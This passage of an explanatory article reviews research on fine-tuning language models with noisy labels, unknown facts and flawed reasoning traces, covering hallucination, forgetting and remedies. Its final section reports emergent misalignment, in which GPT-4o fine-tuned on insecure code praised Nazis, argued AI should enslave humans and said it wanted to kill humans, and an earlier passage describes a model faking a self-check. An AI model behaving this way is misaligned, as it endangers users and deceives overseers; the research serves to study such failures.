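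Steele also derives that the best rank falls as errors become more common, in proportion to (1 + e)^(−1/(2a + 1)), where e is the share of wrong labels and a describes how simple the task is. When a is 1, going from no errors to 40 per cent lowers the best rank by only about 11 per cent, from 16 to roughly 14. The predicted effect on when memorisation begins is larger. The delay is proportional to log(1/e), so it is about three times as long with 5 per cent errors as with 40 per cent. These results rest on simplified training dynamics, and Steele offers them as qualitative guidance for ordinary language-model training.

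Experiments have given mixed results on whether LoRA protects a model from wrong labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, with 40 per cent of review labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9 per cent with LoRA and 75.5 per cent when all its weights were trained, so LoRA gave no protection. But the paper also cites earlier research in which LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust when 20 to 60 per cent of labels were wrong.

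### Why no percentage is safe in general

The overall percentage of wrong examples doesn't show where the errors are. Jiao and colleagues' 5,473 training examples included 3,000 unrelated facts, so only about 23 per cent of the targets were wrong. But half of the examples about the 20 chosen answers were wrong, and that figure is a much better guide to what the largest model learned. If a shop had 100,000 training examples, and 400 of the 500 about returns gave the wrong deadline, its data would be 99.6 per cent correct, but the model would still probably give customers the wrong deadline.

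The break-even point also depends on what the model could do beforehand. When one team trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way on two subjects, training stopped being worthwhile somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent wrong answers on financial texts, but below 30 per cent on science questions.

A developer can still measure the tolerance of a particular model and data set by correcting a sample of the data and training three versions of the model on it: one with the original targets, one with the corrected targets, and one with only the examples that were already correct. Comparing the first two isolates the harm from the errors, because both models get the same amount of fine-tuning. The third shows whether deleting bad examples would be enough, or whether the model needs correct answers to those prompts. Each version needs several runs, since accuracy across four runs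 of Llama-2 ranged from 27 to 96 per cent. The developer should also report test results separately for each subject.

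## Why can correct answers teach a model to make things up?

Even if a developer corrects every false target in a data set, a model trained on it can still invent facts. A true answer may depend on something the model never learned, and SFT trains the model to give that answer anyway. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning. It became a common conjecture about why fine-tuned models hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported statements as fact.

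### One question, two models

Suppose two models are asked, "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The district is in Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda. One model learned this in pretraining, and gives "Punta Gorda" a probability of 0.90 and "I don't know" 0.05. The other has seen very little text about Belize. It gives "I don't know" 0.50 and "Punta Gorda" 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.48 over other towns.

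If the target is "Punta Gorda", the well-informed model has a loss of only 0.11, and the update strengthens an answer it already had. The other model has a loss of 3.91. Storing the fact would lower that loss, but only for this one question. Shifting probability away from "I don't know" would also lower it. If all of that probability moves to the towns in proportion to their current probabilities, Punta Gorda rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and the loss falls to 3.22. The model still has no information about which town is right, but the same shift lowers its loss on every other question it can't answer, so training reinforces assertions it can't support.

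If the target is "I don't know", the poorly informed model learns to give that response when it lacks the answer. The well-informed model has a loss of 3.00 on this target, and the update lowers the score of its correct answer, Punta Gorda. Enough examples like this would teach it to respond "I don't know" even when it could answer correctly.

A fact-checker can't tell which of these lessons an example will teach, because they see the question and the target answer but not the model's probabilities. The same data set may suit one model and harm another. Distillation carries this risk because a large teacher model's answers are likely to contain facts that a smaller student model lacks.

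### Sorting facts by what a model already knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first thorough test of the conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2, a Google model, and short questions generated from Wikidata, an open database of facts. To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four other questions and their answers. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question and more than 15 million overall.

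| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer was right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer was right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer was always wrong, but some samples were right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
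| Unknown | Every answer was wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The researchers then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from zero to 100 per cent. They trained a model on each for 50 passes, by which point it reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about different people, places and works, so a lower score mostly meant the model failed on questions it could have answered before.

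The paper's training curves show that the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm, since a model trained without them scored nearly the same.

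The harm came later, as the unknown facts sank in. Across all the training sets, test accuracy roughly followed a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data known and learned) − 8.3 × (share of data unknown and learned)

In a training set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should therefore lower accuracy by about four percentage points. With that set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0 per cent at the early peak to 38.8 per cent at the end. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from training, at a little over a third of the rate.

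Training only on unknown facts harmed accuracy the most. When its accuracy peaked early in training, that model still answered 95.6 per cent of the highly known test questions correctly, but by the end it answered only 55.8 per cent. Training on "maybe known" facts gave higher overall accuracy than training on highly known ones (43.6 per cent compared with 40.5), apparently because the model learned to retrieve facts it held less firmly.

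The study tested only PaLM 2, which is long out of date, but its result still influenced practice. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers matched their instruction data to what the model had learned in pretraining. However, the experiment mainly measured how many questions the model lost the ability to answer. That is slightly different from Schulman's argument, which concerns questions a model can't answer in the first place.

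### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model may fail to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions are usually like. By the copying argument, the best single guess for all of them is the mixture of targets in the unfamiliar examples. The model should then fall back on this mixture when it is given a new question it can't answer.

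One experiment tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. One model's training set spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. The other model's set did the same for familiar questions, but the target answers for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, while the second moved towards splitting the probability equally between B and C.

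An experiment with trivia questions came closer to Schulman's two cases. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, and it gave that reply more often as familiarity fell. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned at random to familiar and unfamiliar questions. It was no more likely to admit ignorance on a question it couldn't answer than on one it could. So admissions of ignorance in the training data help only if they are paired with questions that the model being trained can't answer.

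The same fallback appears in longer answers. Kang and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned on plot summaries for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet programme. The output described Sam as "a small, yellow, furry dog" who lived with a boy named Jimmy. It matched the training summaries in form and level of detail, but the model had no facts to base it on.

### A guessing habit or a damaged memory?

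More recent work has mostly focused on why learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones. The model may pick up a general habit of answering without grounds, or the new facts may overwrite the old ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. They also tried updating only some of the weights. These models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and appear to store much of the model's factual knowledge. The table gives results for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The old facts are ones that this model knew well but that were not in the fine-tuning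 data.

| Training data | Weights updated | New facts learned | Old facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | All | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts | Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and new facts | Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The model lost old facts as it learned new ones. To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught it invented facts about entities with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a fictional city in Greece, or random codes. Facts about the realistically named entities damaged the model's answers about real places such as Milan, and the damage grew sharply with the number of facts. A million facts about random codes caused almost no damage. Both kinds of fact should have taught the model to answer without grounds, so the researchers conclude that new facts mainly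 interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

That is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Schulman's argument, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Their test excludes questions the model could never answer, such as the one about *Sam and Friends*. New facts may well both damage neighbouring memories and, through their target answers, teach the model what to write when it has no relevant memory.

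Two papers from 2025 disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The models' attention patterns barely changed, and a tiny network with no attention layers behaved similarly. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute most of the damage to the feed-forward layers.

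Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also used invented biographies, but found that models trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a penalty for changes in the attention layers' output reduced the damage. This doesn't settle whether the damage comes from the attention layers or the feed-forward layers, because the attention layers' output also depends on the feed-forward layers below them, so the penalty presumably restrained changes in both. The table from Kaplan and colleagues fits the feed-forward explanation better, because training those layers alone did as much harm as training the whole model.

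A more practical finding from Dang and colleagues is that the distribution of unknown facts matters more than their overall share. Their data covered four types of fact about each person: year of birth, year of death, university and field of study. When they replaced all the examples of one type with facts unknown to the model, its accuracy on that type fell by more than half, for example from 54.9 to 25.2 per cent for years of birth. Accuracy on the other three types, where the training facts were still known, hardly changed. Even a 32-billion-parameter model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy on the affected type.

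The harm was slight if the unknown facts replaced only a small part of one type and the known examples of that type stayed in. When the researchers removed those known examples, even a few unknown ones did severe damage. A possible reason comes from *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024), which proves that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has the right one stored. Known examples reward the model for using the name. If every example about birth years is unfamiliar, writing any plausible year may lower the loss almost as much as using the name.

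Training hurt accuracy more on questions with similar wording than on questions with the same meaning. In one of Dang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to work out whether a person's birth year was odd. After the model was trained on unknown people, its accuracy on tasks of this kind fell by 25.6 per cent. It fell by 16.6 per cent on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, such as whether the year was even, but by only 6.7 per cent on questions that meant the same in different words.

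### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to stop training early, because a model takes longer to learn unknown facts than known ones. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, three passes through the data were enough for a model to learn over 95 per cent of the known training facts but only about half of the unknown ones. Ordinary SFT often runs for about three passes, so it can still teach a model many unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that a data set with many tasks may have no single best moment to stop.

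Another option is to remove the facts that the model doesn't know from the training data. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, this kept accuracy on old facts at 95.8 per cent instead of 78.0. Ghosal and colleagues found that training on the better-known part of a data set worked at least as well as training on all of it. But sorting the facts takes a lot of computation, and the model doesn't learn the ones that are removed. Developers also can't use the removed questions to teach the model when to admit ignorance.

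Relabelling keeps those questions but changes their targets. R-Tuning, a method published in 2023, trains models to decline questions they can't answer, and Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple version by replacing every unknown target with "I don't know". Out of 100 test questions, the model trained on the true answers got 43 right and 57 wrong. The model trained on the relabelled data got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined the rest. Losing roughly seven correct answers to avoid 35 wrong ones is a good trade for a medical assistant, but perhaps not for a quiz. The gain also lasted through long training. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8 per cent both at the early peak and at the end, though by the end it declined slightly more questions.

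Long answers are harder to relabel because most contain some facts that the model knows and others that it doesn't. FLAME, a 2024 method, has the base model answer factual prompts and uses its answers as training targets. This assumes that the model will write only what it knows. According to Gekhman and colleagues, FLAME's developers found that a model became less factual when it was trained on better-informed answers, which drew on retrieved documents.

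In a more recent comparison, though, FLAME did not help. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on 3,468 conversations, using several methods of matching the target answers to what the model already knew. They then asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| Method | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
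|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Cutting claims to which the model gives a low probability | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME's weakness is that the model's own answers contain mistakes, which then become training targets. They also omit facts the model could have stated correctly but didn't. Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and splits it into separate claims. Another model generates five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two of the questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradiction. About 79 per cent of the factual claims passed. A rewriting model then removes the claims that failed, or turns the target into a refusal if too little is left.

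Based on the figures in the table, unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but the number of supported claims halved and the model refused half of the requests. Most of these refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. In a second test, on a wider range of subjects, the model also refused some requests about well-known ones. Becker and colleagues also report a combined score that rises from 34.1 to 76.4 per cent, but much of the rise comes from answering less, because the score counts every refusal as fully accurate. Cutting low-probability claims removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, so it is the better choice for a developer who wants the model to keep answering.

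Developers who need a model to learn new facts can replay known ones. Dang and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts at first, then on known ones. When the known facts made up 20 per cent of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and even 5 per cent helped considerably. The same examples helped much less when they were shuffled in with the rest. Zucchet and colleagues mixed old facts in throughout training and found that this helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

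A developer who replays known facts must first identify them and spend extra computation on them. Some forgetting occurs even with less disruptive training data. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on "maybe known" facts, and about a fifth of its highly known facts dropped to a lower category, although random variation between tests accounts for part of this. They then trained it further on facts that had become "maybe known", while replaying a fifth of the well-known ones, and report that their method increased the knowledge gained at this stage by 24 per cent. Replay protects what a model knows but includes no examples of declining to answer.

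Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which doesn't require replaying separate material. They first train the model for one pass on known facts and freeze a copy of it. As training continues on all the facts, a second term in the loss penalizes differences between the model's predictions and the copy's. This reduced forgetting of old facts from about 15 percentage points to two, and the model learned almost as many new ones. The method requires running the frozen copy alongside the model during this training.

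Self-distillation was also tested on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Accuracy on a set of facts the model had already learned was 85.2 per cent with self-distillation and 79.5 per cent with ordinary SFT, while a language model used as a judge rated the two methods' answers about equally. Training only the attention layers gave slightly higher accuracy, 86.0 per cent, but the judge chose that model's answers less often.

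### Causes that fine-tuning data cannot explain

All these experiments isolate one cause of hallucination, but a model can invent facts without it. Zucchet and colleagues' models began making confident, wrong predictions about unfamiliar people during pretraining, when they began to learn facts about the people in their data. A model would therefore already hallucinate at the start of SFT, even if the SFT targets matched its knowledge perfectly.

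In models people actually use, the causes are hard to separate. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher et al., 2026) compared models fine-tuned on scientific text with the general models they were built from. Overall, the scientific versions were less accurate and cited fewer real publications. They also worded their claims with more certainty, while giving their own text lower probabilities. But the results for factual accuracy varied between model pairs, and the study did not measure which facts were new to each model. The results are therefore consistent with harm from unknown facts but can't show that those facts were the cause.

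Reinforcement learning after SFT can also teach a model to guess. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer to a four-option question and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess scored −1.75 on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3). When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" scored 0, it said "I don't know" more often instead. A developer could therefore use SFT to teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, then undo that training with a reward that scores an admission no higher than a mistake.

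## Why can wrong reasoning still make a model better at reasoning?

To teach a model to solve problems step by step, developers fine-tune it on reasoning traces, the written steps that precede a final answer. They usually check each final answer against a key and discard the traces whose answers are wrong. But in several recent experiments, training on traces with wrong answers improved a model almost as much as training on correct ones, and sometimes more than training on correct solutions written by people.

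### Model-written mistakes and human solutions

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each of several thousand problems. They sorted the solutions by final answer, then fine-tuned smaller models on solutions with right answers, solutions with wrong answers, or correct solutions written by people. For programming problems, a wrong solution was a program that ran but failed at least one test. The table gives the best accuracy each model reached on new problems.

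| Test and model (parameters) | Human solutions | Model-written, right answers | Model-written, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Competition mathematics, Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 56% | 52% | 53% |
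| Python programs, Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Python programs, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Python programs, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 28% | 47% | 45% |

Training on the wrong solutions gave better results than training on the human ones in every row except Qwen's competition mathematics, where the model could already solve 53 per cent of the problems before training. The school mathematics result is the most convincing, because the gaps are large and also appear in average scores. The competition results are weaker. Llama's best score was higher with wrong solutions than with human ones, but its average was lower, at 15 per cent compared with 17.

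Correctness mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42 = 57. The three models scored 34 to 38 per cent after training on right answers and 16 to 21 per cent after training on wrong ones. They learned something even from the wrong solutions, since before training none of them could solve any of the puzzles without being shown examples.

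### One slip in ten steps

A reasoning trace can reach a wrong answer even when almost all of its steps are valid. Suppose a school takes eight classes of 27 pupils to a museum with 24 adults. Each coach holds 48 people and costs £300, tickets cost £6 for a pupil and £9 for an adult, and a grant pays £420 of the bill. The pupils share the rest equally, and the question is how much each pays.

| Step | Working in the trace |
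|---|---|
| 1. Count the pupils | 8 × 27 = 216 |
| 2. Count everyone | 216 + 24 = 240 |
| 3. Find the number of coaches | 240 ÷ 48 = 5 |
| 4. Price the coaches | 5 × £300 = £1,500 |
| 5. Price the pupils' tickets | 216 × £6 = £1,296 |
| 6. Price the adults' tickets | 24 × £9 = £216 |
| 7. Add up the tickets | £1,296 + £216 = £1,512 |
| 8. Add the coaches | £1,512 + £1,500 = £3,012 |
| 9. Subtract the grant | £3,012 − £420 = £2,692 (it is £2,592) |
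| 10. Divide among the pupils | £2,692 ÷ 216 = £12.46 (it should be £12) |

If each step takes 20 tokens, the wrong figures in steps nine and ten make up about ten of the trace's 200 tokens. The other 95 per cent train the model to write valid text, including a sensible plan and eight correct calculations. A developer who checks only final answers would delete the whole trace. By contrast, when the label on a film review is flipped, everything the model is trained to output for that example is wrong.

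Long solutions often fail because of only one or two wrong steps. If a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each step right, it will complete a ten-step solution without error about 60 per cent of the time. The other solutions will contain about 1.2 wrong steps on average.

Chandra and colleagues read 20 real traces with wrong answers and judged that 13 had only minor problems. Of 20 traces with right answers, six contained invalid reasoning. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. One trace set up the right cases but miscounted two of them and answered 15 instead of 9. Another counted the same three combinations three times and got 9 by luck. Filtering by final answer would keep the second trace and discard the first, even though the first has sounder reasoning.

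To test how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate in its training data, the researchers prompted Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions. One calculated the number of lemons needed for lemonade by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. The researchers mixed these solutions with ones that reached the right answer, in varying proportions, and trained the smallest Gemma model on each mixture.

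| Training data | Accuracy on competition mathematics |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 23% |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |
| Ordinary wrong answers only | 19% |
| Human solutions | 17% |

Chandra and colleagues describe the model as tolerating moderate errors, because with 25 per cent flawed traces it still matched the model trained on human solutions. However, it scored five points lower than it did without flawed traces. The difference was larger between ordinary wrong traces and completely flawed ones, although every final answer was wrong in both sets. The model scored 19 per cent after training on the ordinary wrong traces, but 8 per cent after training on the completely flawed ones, which is below its 12 per cent before training. The most likely reason is that the ordinary wrong traces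 contain valid steps.

### Closeness to the model's own writing

Wrong traces beat human solutions even though every step in the human solutions was valid, so valid steps can't explain the difference. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. They measured the loss on each data set at the start of training, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. For the smallest Gemma model, the loss per token was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 or 0.58 on model-written ones, whether their answers were right or wrong. The model therefore gave a typical token a probability of about 0.42 in the human solutions and 0.56 in the model-written ones. By the slope rule, unlikely tokens cause the largest updates, so training on human solutions may change the model's wording more than its method.

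The researchers tested this by having Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding any details. Training on the paraphrases raised the small Gemma model's score in competition mathematics from 17 to 20 per cent. The 9-billion-parameter version's score rose from 30 to 37 per cent, which was higher than its score after training on correct answers written by a model. Qwen's score on Python programs rose from 28 to 46 per cent.

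Closeness may not fully explain these gains. Paraphrasing lowered the text's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, only from 3.996 to 3.873. In the published example, the paraphrase also ends with a "Final Answer" line that the prompt asks for and the human solution lacks, so some of the improvement could come from learning how to present an answer. Closeness also can't explain the harm from completely flawed traces, because their loss started at 0.59, almost the same as for ordinary wrong traces.

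Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that closeness matters in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct mathematics solutions from either a larger Qwen model or a copy of the small model trained with reinforcement learning. The copy's solutions led to higher average scores on reasoning tests outside mathematics than the larger model's did, and a mixture with 30 per cent from the larger model did better still. Part of the gap may again reflect the form of the answers, because after training on the larger model's solutions, the small model scored 1.1 per cent on an exam where most questions have ten options, far worse than guessing.

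A stronger teacher can still be the better choice. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a report on building an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, compares three teachers' solutions to the same problems as training data. The student scored 62.7 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, when trained on the weakest teacher's solutions, and 73.5 per cent when trained on the strongest teacher's.

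### Learning how to work through a problem

Comparing right and wrong traces from the same model removes most of the difference in closeness. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times, which produced 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. They trained separate copies of four models on each set. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests, and on three tests of science, general knowledge and programming.

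| Model (parameters) | Maths: before | Maths: correct traces | Maths: incorrect traces | Other: before | Other: correct traces | Other: incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (1.7 billion) | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 17.1% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 23.7% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
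| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 25.7% | 32.2% | 31.3% |

In mathematics, the models trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7 per cent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and made 94.7 per cent of the improvement. These averages include runs with a different loss function. Under the ordinary loss, Llama made only 79 per cent of the improvement. The incorrect set was also 16 per cent larger than the correct one and must have contained more attempts at hard problems, which could have made up for some of the harm from its errors.

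Yu and colleagues argue that the traces mainly teach habits, such as splitting a problem into parts and carrying a calculation through to the end. In one of their examples, a trace correctly cancels neighbouring terms in a long product but starts counting from 2 instead of 1, so its answer is 503/2 instead of 502. A model can still learn the cancelling method from this trace.

Two of their experiments support this view. In one, they tested models on the same problems used in training. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points after training on only wrong solutions to them, compared with 23.3 points for the copy trained on correct solutions. If it had mainly memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen. In the other, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 643 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. It improved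 about as much on new problems as when it was trained on 3,000 randomly chosen ones, so it can't have needed the answers themselves.

Researchers can deliberately build self-checking into reasoning traces. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, generated puzzle solutions with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last valid step. They fine-tuned models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one wrong turn per solution raised the final Countdown score from 38.9 to 69.7 per cent, but three lowered it to 32.4. Five wrong turns raised the Sudoku score from 14.4 to 28.9 per cent. On an easier pattern puzzle, solutions without wrong turns worked best.

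A visible mistake can therefore be useful when the trace also contains the correction. The museum calculation never corrects its mistake in step nine, so its value would have to come from the plan and the eight correct steps.

Wrong traces may also help by making training less narrow. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that adding wrong traces improved results on subjects outside the training data. The loss fell more slowly with these traces, which reduced overfitting, and the trained models spread probability over more possible continuations when solving problems.

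### Easy problems, hard problems and scarce solutions

Keeping wrong traces seems to help most when a developer has few correct ones. When Yu and colleagues added five wrong traces for each of 512 correct ones, their smallest model's average mathematics score rose from 20.4 to 26.4 per cent. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

Using a much larger set, Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 wrong-answer traces to 39,000 correct ones. The model got better at general reasoning, roughly matching one trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest that the wrong traces contained useful intermediate steps. They also found that larger sets of traces included more of the rarely used solution methods, which models then applied in other subjects. Because they added the wrong traces to the correct ones, the result doesn't show that the wrong traces were as useful as an equal number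 of new correct ones.

Problem difficulty may matter too. Su and colleagues divided a public data set into easy and hard problems and trained models on either correct traces alone or a mix of correct and incorrect ones.

| Test | Easy problems, correct only | Easy problems, mixed | Hard problems, correct only | Hard problems, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.00% | 40.22% | 45.63% | 47.29% |
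| AIME 2025 | 31.25% | 30.63% | 33.13% | 33.54% |
| Programming | 20.79% | 20.07% | 25.81% | 26.88% |

Training on wrong traces lowered every score when the problems were easy and raised every score when they were hard. Hard problems made up 88 per cent of the team's own training data, so the team kept all 1.5 million examples without checking the answers. But most of the differences are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain of 1.66 points on that test equals about half a problem.

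Su and colleagues suggest that wrong traces help a model tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning. That is doubtful for ordinary SFT, because the data doesn't label which traces are wrong. A simpler explanation may be that discarding wrong traces removes many attempts at the hardest problems, including the valid steps in them. Easy problems usually have enough correct solutions already, so wrong traces for them add little except errors.

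### Traces attached to the wrong question

Training a model on valid reasoning does little good if the reasoning answers a different question. Cai and colleagues shuffled their best puzzle solutions so that each puzzle came with the solution to another, leaving the calculations and demonstrations of checking intact. After fine-tuning on these pairs, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing. On Countdown and the pattern puzzles, the models' rewards rose slightly and then stopped improving. By contrast, on all but one type of puzzle, reinforcement learning went much the same way whether models had first been fine-tuned on correct solutions or on wrong solutions to the right puzzles.

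The copying argument explains the difference. When solutions have no connection to their prompts, a model fits the data best by giving every prompt the same mixture of solutions, so it learns to ignore the question. In the museum example, the 27 pupils, 48 seats and £420 in the faulty trace still come from the prompt, so training on it teaches the model to use the information in the prompt.

Because this connection is missing, the shuffled model can reproduce the wording of a check without checking its answer, as it does in one Countdown attempt. It discards its first result, goes back a step and tries again, as the training solutions did. It then reaches 933, outputs "This matches the problem statement", and gives a final expression that uses 36 twice and omits 23, which appeared in its working.

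Noise in the prompt does much less harm if the target still fits it. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) altered the instructions in about 123,000 training examples by deleting, replacing, inserting, misspelling or reordering words. They left the target answers and any accompanying material unchanged. An instruction to translate a sentence into French might become "Translate sentence French", but the English sentence and its correct translation stayed the same.

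Models trained entirely on altered instructions did about as well as those trained on the originals, and sometimes slightly better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.6 per cent on clean exam questions after training on altered instructions, and 78.1 per cent after training on the originals. When the test instructions were also altered, the scores were 72.8 and 71.4 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 58 per cent on school mathematics after training with the words of every instruction in random order, and 56 per cent after training on the originals, though a difference that small could be chance.

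Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the noise stops a model from relying on particular phrases. It may also matter that the target reveals the task. A French sentence after an English one shows that the task is translation, however garbled the instruction is. But the words that define the task still count when someone uses the model. The large Llama model got one test question about the correct order of adjectives wrong after the researchers deleted the words "sentence" and "order".

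### Why false facts are different

Training a model to answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia is still unsafe, because the answer contains no valid steps to outweigh the error and demonstrates no method that would help with another question.

Putting the false fact in a longer answer helps less than the museum example might suggest. A biography with one wrong birth year may teach a model to write good biographies, but it also teaches the wrong year, which matters when a user asks about that person. The reasoning experiments, by contrast, mostly measured accuracy on new problems. A model can apply the museum plan to a different school trip, where the result of 3,012 − 420 is irrelevant.

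The slip in the museum trace is also a random error, and other examples and the pretraining data contain many correct subtractions. If every trace added grants to the bill instead of subtracting them, the model would probably learn to add them too, however many other steps were right. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, because a competent model wrote them. They limit their conclusion mainly to local slips and do not extend it to reasoning that breaks down completely.

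These studies also scored models almost entirely on final answers or on whether programs passed their tests. A model trained on flawed traces could reach more right answers while making more mistakes along the way, like the trace that reached 9 by luck. That would matter to a student who uses the model as a tutor and copies its working.

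## Can wrong answers in one subject change behaviour in others?

Training a model on wrong answers usually teaches it to give wrong answers of the same kind, such as naming Chicago when the answer is Cairo. But in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training on one narrow kind of bad answer could also affect unrelated conversations, making the model praise Nazis, recommend crimes and argue that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the values and goals its developers intended. Nature later published the work as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

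### Code with hidden flaws

The team found the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*. They had been testing whether models can describe habits learned in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code, such as a function that copies a file, and the target response is code that hackers could exploit. The examples don't label the code as insecure. Afterwards the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, so the researchers began asking it about other subjects. When they asked what it wished for, it said it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it.

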